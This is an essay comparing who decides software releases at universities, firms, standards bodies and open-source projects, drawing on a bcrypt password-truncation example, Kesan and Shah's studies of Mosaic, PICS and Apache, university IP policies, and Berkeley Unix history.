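# Who decides what code is released: universities, firms, standards bodies and open-source projects compared

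## What is a decision to release code?

Releasing software means declaring a version of a program finished enough for other people and making it available to them. Who decides this depends largely on where the program comes from. At a university it is often the researcher who wrote the code. A company assigns the decision to an employee or a committee of employees, and a volunteer project may leave it to one programmer or put it to a vote. Standards bodies, which publish the technical rules that let products from different makers work together, decide when a text is ready. A release can spread a mistake, or a default setting that suits its maker, to millions of machines whose owners never heard of the discussion.

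Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as Python or C. People can read and edit it, and other programs turn it into instructions for a machine. Much of it is in libraries, collections of code that do one job, such as checking a password, for any program that uses them. A project keeps its source code in a repository, which holds the main copy and the history of changes to it. Anyone who wants to change the code prepares a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. Someone with permission then merges the patch, which means accepting it into the main copy.

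Merging a change does not by itself give users anything new. The main copy of a busy project may change many times a day, and most of its states are suitable only for the people working on it. To make a release, somebody picks one state, gives it a version number and publishes it. On GitHub, which hosts code for many projects, this takes two steps, which may happen on different dates. According to GitHub's *About releases*, a tag marks a point in the repository's history, and a release packages the code at that point for other people to use.

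The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that houses many open-source projects, defines a release by its audience. Its *Release Policy* describes a release as anything "published beyond the group that owns it". Developers who follow a project's mailing list may share nightly builds and release candidates (versions proposed for release), but the project must not direct the public to them. Any package that the project tells the public to download is a release, whatever the project calls it.

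### Six powers

Everyday talk of "releasing" code conflates at least six powers. The easiest to get is the power to write a patch, since anyone with a copy of the source can do it. Merging and releasing are described above. Licensing code means giving others legal permission to copy, change or pass it on. This power belongs to the copyright owner, who may never have read the code. Deploying code means putting it into operation on machines that people use. Withdrawing code means taking a change back out of the main copy or no longer offering a version, and neither recalls the copies that other people already have.

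Code-hosting tools do little to separate the power to merge code from the power to release it. Under the standard permissions listed in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, anyone who can read a repository may propose a patch and submit a review. The "write" role alone lets a person merge patches, create releases and publish packages. Only an administrator can delete a published package. A project that wants one person to merge and another to release has to set its own rules for that.

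The Apache Software Foundation has rules for releasing code, and a legal reason for them. A release manager assembles a version, and then the project's management committee votes on it. Before the vote, the version is "just a set of files prepared by an individual", according to the Foundation's *Release Creation Process*; afterwards, it is a formal offering of the Foundation. Because the vote makes the release an authorised decision of the organisation, the Foundation can then offer legal protection to the people who wrote and approved the code.

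### A ten-line fix

Passcheck is an invented library that websites use to store and check passwords. When a customer chooses a password, Passcheck scrambles it into a string, known as a hash, from which a thief could not easily recover the original. At login it scrambles whatever the customer types and compares the two hashes. It does the scrambling with bcrypt, a real and widely used method that ignores everything after the first 72 bytes of a password, about 72 characters of plain English. An anonymous user reported this flaw in Passlib, a real Python library, in a complaint titled *Password truncation must trigger an exception*. The complaint shows in a few lines that when the password is 73 letter a's, the library also accepts 72 a's followed by a b.

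An outside programmer, Nadia, notices this in Passcheck and wants it to refuse any new password longer than 72 bytes. The change takes ten lines of code. Who usually holds each power over the change depends on who owns the library.

| Power | University laboratory | Firm | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The student who made Passcheck; Nadia too, if the code is public | An employee | Anyone |
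| Merge | The student | A second employee, after review | A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes |
| Release | The student or the head of the laboratory | A product manager or release team | A release manager, alone or under a vote |
| License | The university or the student, depending on who owns the work | The firm | Nadia, for her own ten lines, on the project's terms |
| Deploy | Each website that uses Passcheck | The firm, if it runs the login service itself | Each website that uses Passcheck |
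| Withdraw | The student | The firm | The maintainers |

In a university laboratory, one person may make nearly all the decisions about releasing code. The student reads Nadia's email, merges her changes and publishes a new version the same evening. His supervisor could overrule him but has quite possibly never opened the file. Licensing is the exception. If the university owns the student's code, changing the license may require consent from its technology transfer office, which handles the ownership and licensing of what researchers make. Some laboratories have written rules about who may do what. Under Bihorac Lab's *Your Role & Permissions*, contributors may submit changes, but only maintainers and those above them may merge. Anyone who wants a different role applies to a supervisor or project lead, so the people in charge of the research also decide who has authority over the code.

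If a firm owns Passcheck and keeps the source to itself, Nadia cannot write the patch. She can only report the flaw and wait. The firm's great advantage is in deployment, at least where it runs the service on its own machines. Okta (2024), a company that manages logins for other organisations, described a bug with the same cause. It had been storing a bcrypt hash of each user's ID, username and password joined together, and when the username had 52 characters or more, the password fell outside the part of the input that bcrypt uses. Under certain further conditions, someone could then log in without the right password. Okta had shipped the bug in an ordinary release on 23 July 2024. Its staff found it on 30 October and replaced bcrypt in the running service that day, two days before the date on the public advisory. Because Okta made both changes on its own machines, customers could not choose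 a version and had nothing to install.

Gopher Robot (2022), in *[crypto] bcrypt* reported a real case close to the open-source example, the merging of such a fix for the Go programming language. Roland Shoemaker proposed the change, which added nine lines to the library and a test. Two reviewers, Damien Neil and Jason McNeil, marked it as good but said someone else had to approve it. Filippo Valsorda did, and Gopher Robot, an automated account, merged it. Apache allows less automation for releases, which still require the committee's approval and a human signature.

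A website that uses Go's library gets the fix only when its own programmers install a version that contains it. Other projects with the same flaw had to decide for themselves what to do about it. The maintainers of Python's bcrypt package made the same choice as Go in version 5.0.0, which rejects long passwords that earlier versions had silently shortened.

Open-source projects also differ in licensing and withdrawal. Their licences let anyone release the code, so what a project keeps for itself is mostly its name. According to a draft process page from Apache ZooKeeper, an Apache Software Foundation project, anyone may release the source, but outsiders may not call their release "Apache" without written permission. Every official Apache release stays in a permanent archive, even after the project deletes it from the download page. A change is easier to withdraw before release. In the Linux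 kernel, a patch that breaks something that used to work will almost certainly be removed during the stabilisation period if nobody fixes it, according to the kernel documentation's *Followthrough*.

### Why a standards body differs

A standards body would not normally own Passcheck, but it might own the specification for how every password library should handle the seventy-third byte. The specification is its product, and the accompanying code is there to explain or check the text. That code consists of a reference implementation, which shows how the specification is meant to work, and tests that other people's programs should pass.

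The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets standards for web pages and browsers. Under its *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), publishing means producing a version that appears in W3C's public index of technical reports, labelled with its stage of maturity. A Working Draft may be unstable, and the working group that writes it need not agree on all of its content. A Candidate Recommendation has already had wide review, and W3C publishes it so that programmers will build it and find out whether it works. W3C (2025) dropped one stage, the Proposed Recommendation, and moved the review by its member organisations to the candidate stage.

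Five of the six powers have rough equivalents here. Editors write the text, the group agrees on what goes in, the consortium publishes, participants promise royalty-free licences on their patents, and the group records errors for later correction. The sixth power, deployment, has no equivalent. A finished Recommendation has no effect on any machine until a firm or project decides to write, merge and release code that follows it, and any of them may decline.

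### Four institutions that share people and money

University researchers and students write code mainly to study something else. Their careers depend more on publications than on products, so a release tends to be a by-product of their research. A firm pays programmers to write code that it sells or that helps it sell something else. It usually owns the code and can keep it secret. At a standards body, engineers, many of whom work for firms, agree on specifications. W3C gives votes to member organisations, while the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, lets any individual take part. An open-source project develops code under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share it. A foundation or a company may back the project, or it may have no legal existence.

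Real organisations can fit more than one of these types. Neil used a Google email address to review the Go patch, and McNeil used one from another company. SQLite, a small database program whose code anyone may copy, looks like an open-source project from outside, but a single company, Hwaci, employs all its developers. Hwaci helps to pay for the work by selling warranties of legal title to customers whose lawyers want one. The Linux kernel's documentation assumes that developers have employers and may change them.

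### Three questions

The differences become clear when we ask who decides, by what criteria, and how outside criticism reaches the decider. Shah and Kesan (2001) asked similar questions about an earlier generation of internet software in *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*.

It can be hard to tell from a project's documents who decides. In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026) searched 8,000 popular GitHub projects for governance files and found non-empty ones in only 54. They looked only for files with "governance" in the name, so some projects will have put their rules elsewhere, but the gap between 54 and 8,000 is too wide for this to explain much of it. Job titles don't help much either, because a "maintainer" in one project reviews code, manages releases, sorts bug reports and leads the community, while another project splits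 those duties among several people.

Criteria can conflict even within ten lines of code. When greggles opened an issue about bcrypt's limit on password length for Drupal, a system for running websites, a developer called catch doubted that refusing long passwords would make anyone safer. The developer granted that refusing them would be more honest, since users would know they were shortening their passwords, but said that people whose old passwords suddenly failed at login would be baffled. The Go developers had faced the same problem and compromised. Their code refuses long passwords when a user sets a new one but still accepts them at login, because rejecting them there would have made stored hashes useless.

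People may be free to read code without having any say in its release. SQLite is a clear example. Its developers have given the code to the public, but they describe the project as "not open-contribution" and have refused patches from people who have not signed a legal declaration. Simon Willison (2025) recorded a later wording, according to which a process for accepting patches exists but is seldom worth the trouble for small changes. Critics of SQLite can read all the code, suggest changes and start a fork, a separate version under their own control, but they have no right to take part in decisions about the original.

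A right to comment also does not guarantee an answer. *PASSWORD_BCRYPT truncates password longer than 72 bytes silently* (yohgaki, 2014) reported the bcrypt flaw in July 2014 to the developers of PHP, a programming language used for many websites. The public tracker accepted the report and let other people vote on it. When the entry was last modified, in December 2020, it was still open and had no developer assigned.

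W3C's rules give commenters a stronger claim to an answer. Its working groups "should formally address" any substantive comment on a specification, though much else in the same rules is a "must". A formal objection carries more weight, because if the staff cannot resolve it, W3C sends it to a council, which has to decide whether to uphold it. In Linux, the duty to answer falls instead on whoever submits a patch. They have to respond to the reviewers, and if they post the patch again without doing so, they are unlikely to get any further with it.

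## What did an early comparison of the four institutions find?

When Rajiv Shah and Jay Kesan compared the four institutions, legal scholars had recently taken up the idea that the design of software governs people much as statutes do. A browser that lets websites track their visitors by default, for example, settles a question of privacy whether or not any legislature has debated it. Shah, then a doctoral student in communications at the University of Illinois, and Kesan, who taught law there, thought that hardly anyone had studied how code gets made, although many people had studied how statutes get made. They gave a first answer in a 2001 conference paper, which by 2004 had grown into a law-review article of more than a hundred pages. Kesan and Shah's *Deconstructing Code* takes the comparison with law about as far as it will go. It treats institutions as the legislatures, pressure from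 customers and politicians as the equivalent of campaign money, and the finished program as the bill.

They sort the makers of code into universities, firms, "consortia" and the open-source movement. Their term "consortia" is narrower than "standards bodies". It includes groups such as W3C and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) but not official organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization. According to figures cited in the comparison, official organisations of this kind took more than seven years on average to finish an international standard.

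The researchers wrote a case history for each type of institution. Mosaic, the first popular web browser, represents universities, and Netscape's cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, represent firms. The consortium case is PICS, a W3C scheme for labelling web pages, and the open-source case is Apache, a program that sends web pages to the people who request them. The researchers interviewed some of the designers, including Lou Montulli of Netscape and the two leaders of the PICS work. For Mosaic and Apache, they relied mostly on published histories, old mailing lists and other people's interviews.

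Their answers in 2004 to the questions of decider, criteria and public comment come out roughly like this:

| Institution | Who decides | By what criteria | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | The developer or the head of the project | Their own discretion | Not open to it |
| Firm | Managers | Mainly profit | Not open to it; firms often conceal their plans |
| Consortium | Depends on its rules: the director at W3C; the working group and a steering group at the IETF | Whatever the members choose | Throughout at the IETF; on the finished text at W3C, sometimes earlier |
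| Open-source project | Anything from a voting core group (Apache) to one person (Linux) | The developers' discretion | Usually public throughout |

Only the entry for firms has much detail on criteria. In universities and open-source projects, the people who write the code follow their own preferences, and the members of a consortium follow theirs collectively. Kesan and Shah, with PICS in mind, conclude from this that a consortium may approve a standard that nobody ends up using, whereas a firm would not put that much effort into a product without a market.

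### A student's browser and a university's licence

In November 1992 Marc Andreessen, a student programmer at the university's National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), saw a demonstration of the web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented at the physics laboratory CERN. A few days later he downloaded Midas, an early browser, and began sending its author, Tony Johnson, lists of faults and proposed improvements. He was in much the same position as Nadia with her ten lines. Johnson, who thought of himself as a physicist first, replied that he was happy with Midas as it was.

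Andreessen wrote his own browser with Eric Bina, a staff member. They started in December 1992, with their manager's approval, and had a usable test version in January. They worked quickly partly because CERN had given away libwww, a library of web code that provided much of the groundwork. Andreessen himself announced new versions and took bug reports on www-talk, the mailing list for the web's developers. Berners-Lee remembered sending him a bug report and getting the fix by email two hours later.

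One of these releases, Mosaic, settled a question for people outside the laboratory. While subscribers to www-talk were still discussing how web pages should include pictures, Andreessen added an image tag to HTML, the language of web pages, built it into Mosaic and announced it. Berners-Lee disliked this because other people might add their own tags until the language fragmented. Mosaic was popular enough that the tag became standard anyway.

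The programmers lost their independence because Mosaic became so popular. NCSA had shown little interest at first, but it formally took over the project after noticing the number of downloads, and meetings grew to forty people or more. In December 1993 the *New York Times* ran an article on Mosaic with a photograph of NCSA's director and the project coordinator, but not the programmers. Andreessen graduated that month, and within the next year most of the team had followed him to the company that became Netscape.

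The University of Illinois claimed ownership of the Mosaic browser, and its developers never controlled the licensing. The university let academic institutions and United States government agencies use the source code internally. It sold commercial rights to about a dozen companies, then in mid-1994 gave all future commercial licensing to one firm, Spyglass. Kesan and Shah report that the university earned seven million dollars this way, about four per cent of Netscape's browser revenue in 1996 alone. NCSA stopped developing Mosaic at the end of 1996. Kesan and Shah, both at Illinois, add in a footnote that the university lost many times what it earned from licensing in alumni donations by trying to exclude the students. They give no figure for the donations, and the claim reads more like exasperation with their own university than a finding.

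### PICS

The Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) came about because of the Communications Decency Act, which the United States Senate approved in June 1995. The bill would make it unlawful to send indecent material to minors over the internet. IBM and AT&T had already asked W3C to look into labelling web pages, but nothing had happened. After the Senate vote, Microsoft, Netscape and a third company set up their own group because they doubted that W3C could move quickly enough. IBM would not join a group that Microsoft had founded, and by September the rival group had merged its effort into W3C's.

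PICS was a common format for labels that rated websites for content such as nudity or violence. A website could rate itself, or an outside organisation could publish ratings of other people's sites, and a browser would block whatever a parent had chosen to block. Two teams of four or five people wrote the specification by email and telephone while about ten others commented on drafts, although elsewhere the comparison gives the size of the whole group as a dozen. As of 2004 nobody had published the teams' messages. James Miller of W3C, who led the work with Paul Resnick of AT&T, told the researchers that the deadline of Thanksgiving 1995 was "a political decision", because opponents of the Act had a court date in December. The group published its draft for public review in November, and W3C made PICS a Recommendation in December 1996.

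PICS served its sponsors' purpose in court. W3C's chairman testified about it, and the plaintiffs presented it as a less restrictive alternative to a ban. When the Supreme Court struck the Act down in June 1997, it reasoned that a burden on adult speech is unacceptable if something less restrictive would work as well. Work on software for PICS then mostly stopped. By 2001 about 120,000 of some thirty million websites, or 0.4 per cent, carried its labels. News organisations refused to rate themselves. Hardly anyone offered to rate other people's pages, because the companies that sold filtering software could not see who would pay for ratings alone.

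Kesan and Shah blame the process for PICS's decline, because the filtering companies and the parents were not members of the group and a consortium answers to its members. That is plausible, but Miller gave them a simpler explanation, which was that the group would never have come together without the bill. Once the bill was dead, PICS might have faded even with full consultation. The public review does seem to have come too late to matter much. Free-speech organisations had been friendly or neutral while PICS was useful against the Act, and the American Civil Liberties Union did not publish its report on the dangers of such labels until 1997, after W3C had finished.

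### Apache

NCSA also produced a web server, the program that sends pages to browsers. Rob McCool wrote it in 1993 from CERN's server code, and NCSA put it in the public domain, so anyone could change it and pass it on. McCool later said that this was Andreessen's decision. Andreessen had watched firms abandon Gopher, an earlier system for finding information on the internet, when the University of Minnesota began to ask for commercial licences. The server soon became the most widely used on the web.

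By 1995 the programmers of NCSA's web server had left, and nobody there was fixing it promptly. People who ran websites on it wrote their own patches and posted them, mostly to the www-talk mailing list. Anyone who wanted them had to download the official version and apply the patches one by one. In February Brian Behlendorf, who worked on the website of *Wired* magazine, helped to start a separate mailing list to collect the patches. The group applied the first batch to NCSA's version 1.3 and released the result in April 1995 as Apache, a name explained as a pun on "a patchy server".

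Thomas Østerlie, whose thesis on Apache the comparison draws on, described the group as disgruntled customers. They had no authority from NCSA and needed none, because the server code was in the public domain. The University of Illinois later claimed copyright in version 1.5, NCSA's last release, but Apache was already out by then. The university had licensed its browser to companies and given its server away, and only the server's code flourished in other hands. This suggests that the licences may have mattered, though the browser also had to compete with Netscape, while the server had no free rival.

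For the next two months almost nobody worked on Apache, because everyone could see that the old code needed rewriting and nobody wanted to do it. In June Robert Thau announced what he called a garage project, a new server that he had written by himself in about a month. It was built from separate modules, so people could work on one part without disturbing the rest, and within a few months it had replaced the NCSA code. Apache later had about fifteen core developers, who wrote roughly four-fifths of the new features and voted on releases. More than 400 people contributed code, and 3,000 reported problems. Some years later the other developers forced Thau out, according to Østerlie because many of them thought he had become too much of an authority.

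### The surprise about speed

Kesan and Shah had expected firms to develop code fastest and were somewhat surprised to find that they did not. Mosaic took about two months to reach a working test version, and by Andreessen's account Netscape's programmers had their first browser and server in about the same time. The PICS group needed three months from its first meeting to a public draft, and Apache made its first release two months after its mailing list opened. Kesan and Shah conclude that speed depends most on how well a project is managed.

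The four times are similar, but the amounts of work were very different. Apache's first release consisted of patches to a finished program, and Netscape's programmers had already written one browser. The comparison also did not measure management. All four main cases moved quickly, so its examples of slow projects come from elsewhere: a music-industry consortium that promised secure digital players by Christmas 1999 and had made no progress by 2001, and the hundreds of open-source projects that never get beyond a rough version.

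The closest comparison suggests that rules matter too. In 1995 an IETF working group and a small private team at W3C were both working on the problem that PICS addressed. Anyone could join the IETF group, and by the end of the year it was still arguing over the basic approach, while the W3C team had a draft. The IETF then left the subject to W3C. The main difference between the groups was who could take part, but W3C's members also had a court date to meet, and the IETF group may have become discouraged once it knew that someone else was nearly done.

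### Two versions, two answers about universities

The 2001 and 2004 versions of Shah and Kesan's comparison disagree about universities, so they shouldn't be cited interchangeably on that point. In 2001 Shah and Kesan listed "public review of code" as a feature of university work. They wrote that researchers decide in private, but that academic norms encourage outsiders to comment and criticise once the first version of the code is out. In 2004 they described the university's process as closed to public comment, because researchers have no obligation to consider it. A footnote adds that publishing one's work is a matter of dissemination.

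Both versions use the same evidence. Each quotes a message that Andreessen posted in February 1993, when somebody asked why he cared what strangers thought of Mosaic, since they were not NCSA's customers. He answered, "you literally are our customer", and said how much the group's criticism improved the program. The first version uses the message to illustrate public review, while the second moves it to a footnote in the section on how widely institutions distribute their code.

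The earlier version of the comparison tested whether outsiders could comment, and the later one tested whether anyone had to listen to them. Either test is fair, but in 2004 Kesan and Shah applied the second to universities and the first to open-source projects, which they count as public because their discussions are open and anyone may report a fault. Apache's volunteers were no more obliged to act on a report than Andreessen was. Applying the same test to both institutions removes most of the contrast between their rows in the table.

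The versions also differ on what a university expects of its researchers. In the 2001 version, they are "obliged to make their code publicly available". The 2004 version presents release as merely the obvious choice and describes a growing trend for universities to restrict code to earn money from it. The Mosaic licences fit the later wording much better.

The treatment of the IETF has also changed. The 2001 paper covers it separately from the four types because it writes standards and no code, and because its process resembles that of an open-source project, with free entry, public discussion and free documents. The first reason is weak, since PICS was also a specification and W3C wrote software mainly to test its standards. The resemblance to open source is the better reason. In the paper, Nathaniel Borenstein, who wrote the IETF's standard for email attachments and similar content, recalls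 that Steve Jobs once asked him for changes. Borenstein refused because he thought it absurd that a famous executive's opinion should outweigh the community's debate. W3C, by contrast, charged its members between 5,000 and 50,000 dollars a year at the time and let each working group decide whether to meet in private.

By 2004 both bodies were listed under "consortia". That row of the table is not very informative because it covers both an organisation that anyone could join and one that most people could not afford to join. Whether the public can take part seems to be separate from the type of institution, and the earlier paper came closer to making that distinction.

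### Does one case stand for a type?

Kesan and Shah accept that their cases do not represent all code, and they add examples from other projects to compensate. Because they use each example to illustrate a point, the examples cannot show how often the pattern fails. Mosaic is an odd choice for the typical university project even by their own account. They say that universities work slowly, neglect users who need help and care little about ease of use, then explain that Mosaic was unusual in all of these ways. They presumably picked Mosaic because it was famous, and its fame came from these differences.

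The cases are also not independent. Mosaic was built on CERN's code, its programmers went on to found Netscape, Apache began as patches to the server they left behind, and Netscape belonged to the group of companies behind PICS. All of this happened in the few years when the web was new, and much of it on one mailing list. If Apache's developers behaved differently from Netscape's, the cause might be that Apache was a volunteer project and Netscape a firm, but it might as easily be the difference between servers and browsers, or between Behlendorf and Andreessen.

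The best evidence that institutions have an effect comes from Mosaic's programmers, who moved from NCSA to Netscape. One of them, John Mittelhauser, said of their time at NCSA that "we didn't really care about quality". At Netscape, where they had to sell the result, the same people introduced formal quality checks. This is stronger evidence than any comparison between the four cases, because the people and the kind of program stayed the same while the employer changed. The contrast between Andreessen and Berners-Lee is evidence against an effect. Both worked at publicly funded research institutions, which the comparison treats as one type, but they made opposite design choices. Berners-Lee's browser let people write web pages as easily as read them, while Andreessen's dropped the writing and added pictures. The comparison attributes this to the two men wanting to impress different groups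 of peers, which may well be right but has little to do with the type of institution.

The authors did check one expectation, that open-source developers would write tools that protect privacy because they feel little commercial pressure to collect personal data. They searched SourceForge, then a popular home for such projects, and found only one working program that dealt with privacy and cookies, which a firm had originally written. They suggest that skilled programmers can already protect themselves, or that developers hope to impress employers who have no interest in privacy. Both explanations are sensible, but a theory that can explain many privacy tools and almost none equally well does not yet predict very much.

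Others have since looked at how values get into code, though not always by comparing institutions. Couture (2017), in *Values and Configuration of Users in the Design of Software Source Code*, studied two free and open-source projects and analysed two controversies in which choices about the source code could favour some groups of people over others. This supports the premise that code carries values. Because both projects were of the same type, the study doesn't show whether a firm or a university would have arrived at different code. Testing that would require several projects of each type, or records kept as a single program changed hands.

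## Who decides at a university?

Kesan and Shah say that the developer or the head of the project controls code at a university. But the written rules of American universities are based on ownership, and the owner is usually the university. A researcher who posts a program online may therefore be giving away the employer's property.

### Two universities' rules

Under MIT's *13.1 Intellectual Property*, last revised in January 2023, the institute owns whatever its people make with its funds or in the course of their jobs. Its funds include grants and even gifts that a donor earmarked for one researcher. Students keep most of their coursework and the copyright in their theses, but MIT normally owns any software that a thesis describes. If the student who wrote Passcheck had written it on a grant at MIT, he would own his thesis chapter about it but not the software.

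At MIT, authors must promptly disclose work that the university owns to its Technology Licensing Office. The office's *Software & Open Source Protection* describes how to release code under an open-source licence. The authors confirm that their sponsors agree, file a disclosure and list any code they took from elsewhere, with its licence. The office checks that no current research grant prevents the release and that the head of the department, laboratory or centre has approved it. The authors may post the code only after the office approves. They can also ask MIT to return ownership to them, which it may do if that would make the work more likely to benefit the public and would not break a promise to a sponsor.

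The University of Minnesota, whose licence fees had put firms off Gopher in the 1990s, now leaves more to the people who wrote the code. It too owns software that employees write in their jobs and students write in their research. But its *Reporting Inventions or Software*, amended in December 2025, lets the contributors release that software under a common open-source licence if they all agree, the public can easily get it, and they all think this is a good way to spread it. Because they must all agree, a former student who wrote one module can block the release. Contributors must report software that contains an invention to the technology transfer office, Technology Commercialization, but reporting most other software is optional. They cannot give away patent rights or override a promise to a sponsor.

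Minnesota makes an exception for software that connects to the university's own systems, including its logins. The authors must report it before an open release, and it goes through a security assessment. A version of Passcheck that connected to the campus login would have to wait for that assessment.

The office's own guide, the University of Minnesota's *Releasing Software*, is stricter than the policy. It says the office "must first verify" that code is eligible for an open licence, looking at funding, patents, commercial interest and third-party code. A researcher who has read only the policy could reasonably post code without contacting the office. The policy presumably outranks the guide, but a cautious researcher will follow the guide and write to the office first.

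Federal funding is a large part of why universities control software releases. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's *IP Policy FAQs* (2021) covers the case of a professor who wants to give away software written on a federal grant. The university has to own the software to keep its contract with the government, and the professor has to disclose it so that the university can report to the agency. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign has a blunter rule. According to a chart its library publishes, staff should not put university-owned software on GitHub without the technology office's authorisation.

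Rules of this kind suit a finished invention better than a program that changes every week. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, allows for this by not requiring a new disclosure when developers fix a bug in software they have already disclosed or released as open source, if the change is less than a quarter of the existing software. Nadia would not need to file one for her ten lines.

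### What the rules leave to the researcher

These offices ask who paid for the code, whether it contains an invention and whose other code is in it. Apart from Minnesota's security assessment, they don't check whether the program works. Kesan and Shah's account is therefore right about most daily decisions, but it leaves out a veto that someone else holds at the start.

Researchers' criteria for releasing code follow from what universities reward. Because reputation goes to whoever is first with a finding, as Kesan and Shah note, and laboratories seldom have staff to spare for documentation, researchers tend to consider code ready for release when the paper is ready.

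Long-lived research software tends to move beyond one person's control. *Open Source Software Sustainability Models* (Ye, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) profiled ten programs that people in cancer research regarded as models of lasting software. Most had a management committee as well as a development team. A few tested heavily before a release. 3D Slicer, a program for viewing medical images, continuously ran about 700 tests on its core, though its developers did not check the extensions that other people contributed. Globus, a service for moving research data, had at least one engineer other than the author review code before it went live. The group chose the ten programs by a vote on the best examples, and the list included Linux, so the ordinary laboratory program is probably much less well looked after.

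Some universities have also set up open-source program offices, which advise researchers on licences and on running a project. Johns Hopkins University opened one in 2019. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of research, has paid for others, including a network across six University of California campuses. Such an office can tell a researcher whom to ask and which licence will be approved, which is very useful where the policy and the guide disagree, but it does not own the code. Minnesota's policy, as revised at the end of 2025, assigns assessment to Technology Commercialization and the university's information technology office, and MIT's process goes through its licensing office. Neither gives an open-source program office any part in approving a release.

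### Berkeley Unix and its two networks

Berkeley Unix went through nearly every arrangement described so far. Unix is an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer. It was developed at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and AT&T licensed it to universities for very little, with the source code. In the late 1970s Bill Joy, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, began sending out tapes of additions to Unix, which he called the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD. Marshall Kirk McKusick, a fellow student who later helped to run the project, recalls in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999) that Joy assembled the tapes, answered the telephone and worked in users' suggestions single-handedly.

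Outside funding gave people beyond the university a say in the decisions. From 1980 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid Berkeley to develop the system for research groups that the agency funded. DARPA's contract monitor set up a steering committee with members from Bell Laboratories, several universities and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the firm that had built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The committee met twice a year from 1981 to 1983 to guide the design. AT&T also had some influence. When Berkeley wanted to call a release 5BSD, AT&T objected that customers would confuse it with AT&T's System V, so Berkeley called it 4.1BSD.

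The hardest choice concerned TCP/IP, the rules by which computers on the internet exchange data. BBN had given Berkeley an early version of its TCP/IP code, which Joy tuned and rebuilt, and more than a thousand sites licensed the system that contained it. In June 1985 McKusick and Mike Karels, who by then led the work, announced that the next version of the system, 4.3BSD, would come out later that summer. BBN pointed out that Berkeley had never adopted its finished code, and complained to DARPA that BBN was supposed to write the protocol and Berkeley only the interface to it.

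Karels compared the two versions and decided to borrow BBN's good ideas but keep the Berkeley code, because thousands of users had already tested it. As a compromise, he offered to ship both and let each site choose. DARPA refused because machines running different versions might not work together properly. It sent both to a programmer at the Ballistics Research Laboratory whom each side accepted as neutral. After a month of testing, he reported that Berkeley's code was more efficient and BBN's handled congestion better. But BBN's crashed under some of the stress tests, while Berkeley's passed them all. DARPA chose Berkeley's, and 4.3BSD came out in June 1986, about a year late.

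This account comes from the winning side. A programmer whom BBN hired in 1983 to work on Berkeley's version recalled in *Early Unix networking*, a mailing-list message, that by 1985 BBN had rewritten its own code to use Berkeley's interface. So BBN was offering a usable replacement, not just defending old work. Its decision to hire someone to work on Berkeley's version suggests that it took that version seriously as well.

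Karels, as head of the project, decided the technical question, but the funder overruled him on the release. It would not let him publish two versions and delayed the one he preferred until an outsider had tested it. Few critics of university code have been able to appeal to a funder.

### Giving the code away

Until the late 1980s anyone who wanted BSD needed a source licence from AT&T, because each release contained some AT&T code. As the price of those licences rose, makers of networking products asked Berkeley for the networking code by itself, since Berkeley and its contributors had written all of it. Berkeley released this code as Networking Release 1, which anyone could copy, change and sell as long as they credited the university.

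McKusick dates this release to June 1989 and gives its price as 1,000 dollars, but he seems to have misremembered both. Bostic (1988) posted the announcement, *V1.73 (BSD Networking Software, Release #1)*, to a mailing list. It is from December 1988, gives the price as 400 dollars and has McKusick's own name at the bottom. The Regents of the University of California (1993), who govern the university, told a court that the release came out in November 1988, and Salus (2005) writes in *The Daemon, the GNU and the Penguin* that the release's developers announced it at a workshop that month.

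Berkeley could do this because of its agreements with AT&T. A 1981 licence allowed research on Unix if the university published the results and charged the public no more than the cost of copying and shipping. In 1984 AT&T changed its definition of licensed software in a way that seemed to cover anything derived from Unix. The university asked for a meeting, and in May 1985 AT&T confirmed in writing that it claimed no ownership of Berkeley's modifications. Any file that contained AT&T code still counted as AT&T's. Whether Berkeley could give a file away therefore depended only on whether any AT&T code remained in it.

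Keith Bostic, a programmer in the group, proposed applying that test to the whole system. Karels and McKusick agreed to deal with the kernel, the core of the system, if he could replace the hundreds of small programs around it, though they expected to hear no more of the idea. At conferences and over the network, Bostic asked for volunteers to rewrite each program from its published description, offering only a credit in return. Within eighteen months, volunteers had rewritten nearly all the important ones. The three men then went through the kernel file by file and removed the code that came from AT&T, except in six files they could not easily rewrite. They decided to release everything else.

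Kirk McKusick, a member of the research staff and not a professor, said in a sworn statement that he was in charge of developing the distribution (*Second Declaration of Dr. Kirk McKusick*, 1993). For this release, though, the group asked the university's administration, which agreed after much internal debate and a check of the method for identifying AT&T's code. The release was nearly a whole operating system, but the programmers called it Networking Release 2 because a new name would have meant a new licence and going back to the university's lawyers. It came out in June 1991.

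### The lawsuit

Within six months Bill Jolitz, an outside programmer, had written the six missing files and put a complete system online for free. In January 1992 a new company, Berkeley Software Design, Inc. (BSDI), began selling its own completed version for $995. Its advertisements offered 99 per cent off AT&T's price and gave the telephone number 1-800-ITS-Unix. In April 1992 AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories (USL) sued BSDI for taking its code and trade secrets.

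BSDI answered that it was using files the University of California gave to anyone who asked, plus six more files that it was happy to discuss. The judge told USL to base its complaint on those six files or have it dismissed. USL also sued the university. The amended complaint in the *USL vs. BSDI Historical Archive*, kept by the Unix historians at TUHS, is from July 1992. *AT&T Unit Sues UC Berkeley*, a news report of the time, noted that the case had drawn attention to ties between the university's research group and BSDI. The university's lawyers maintained that the two had no affiliation.

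In March 1993 Judge Dickinson Debevoise refused to stop the distribution. He found that USL had probably lost its copyright in the version of Unix at issue, because AT&T had handed out copies without the copyright notice that American law then required. He could not tell whether the Berkeley code contained any trade secrets. In the passages that Salus reprints, he also read the licence much as Berkeley did, as allowing the university to distribute the rest without restriction once it had removed AT&T's proprietary material. The ruling decided only whether sales could continue until a trial, and the parties settled before then.

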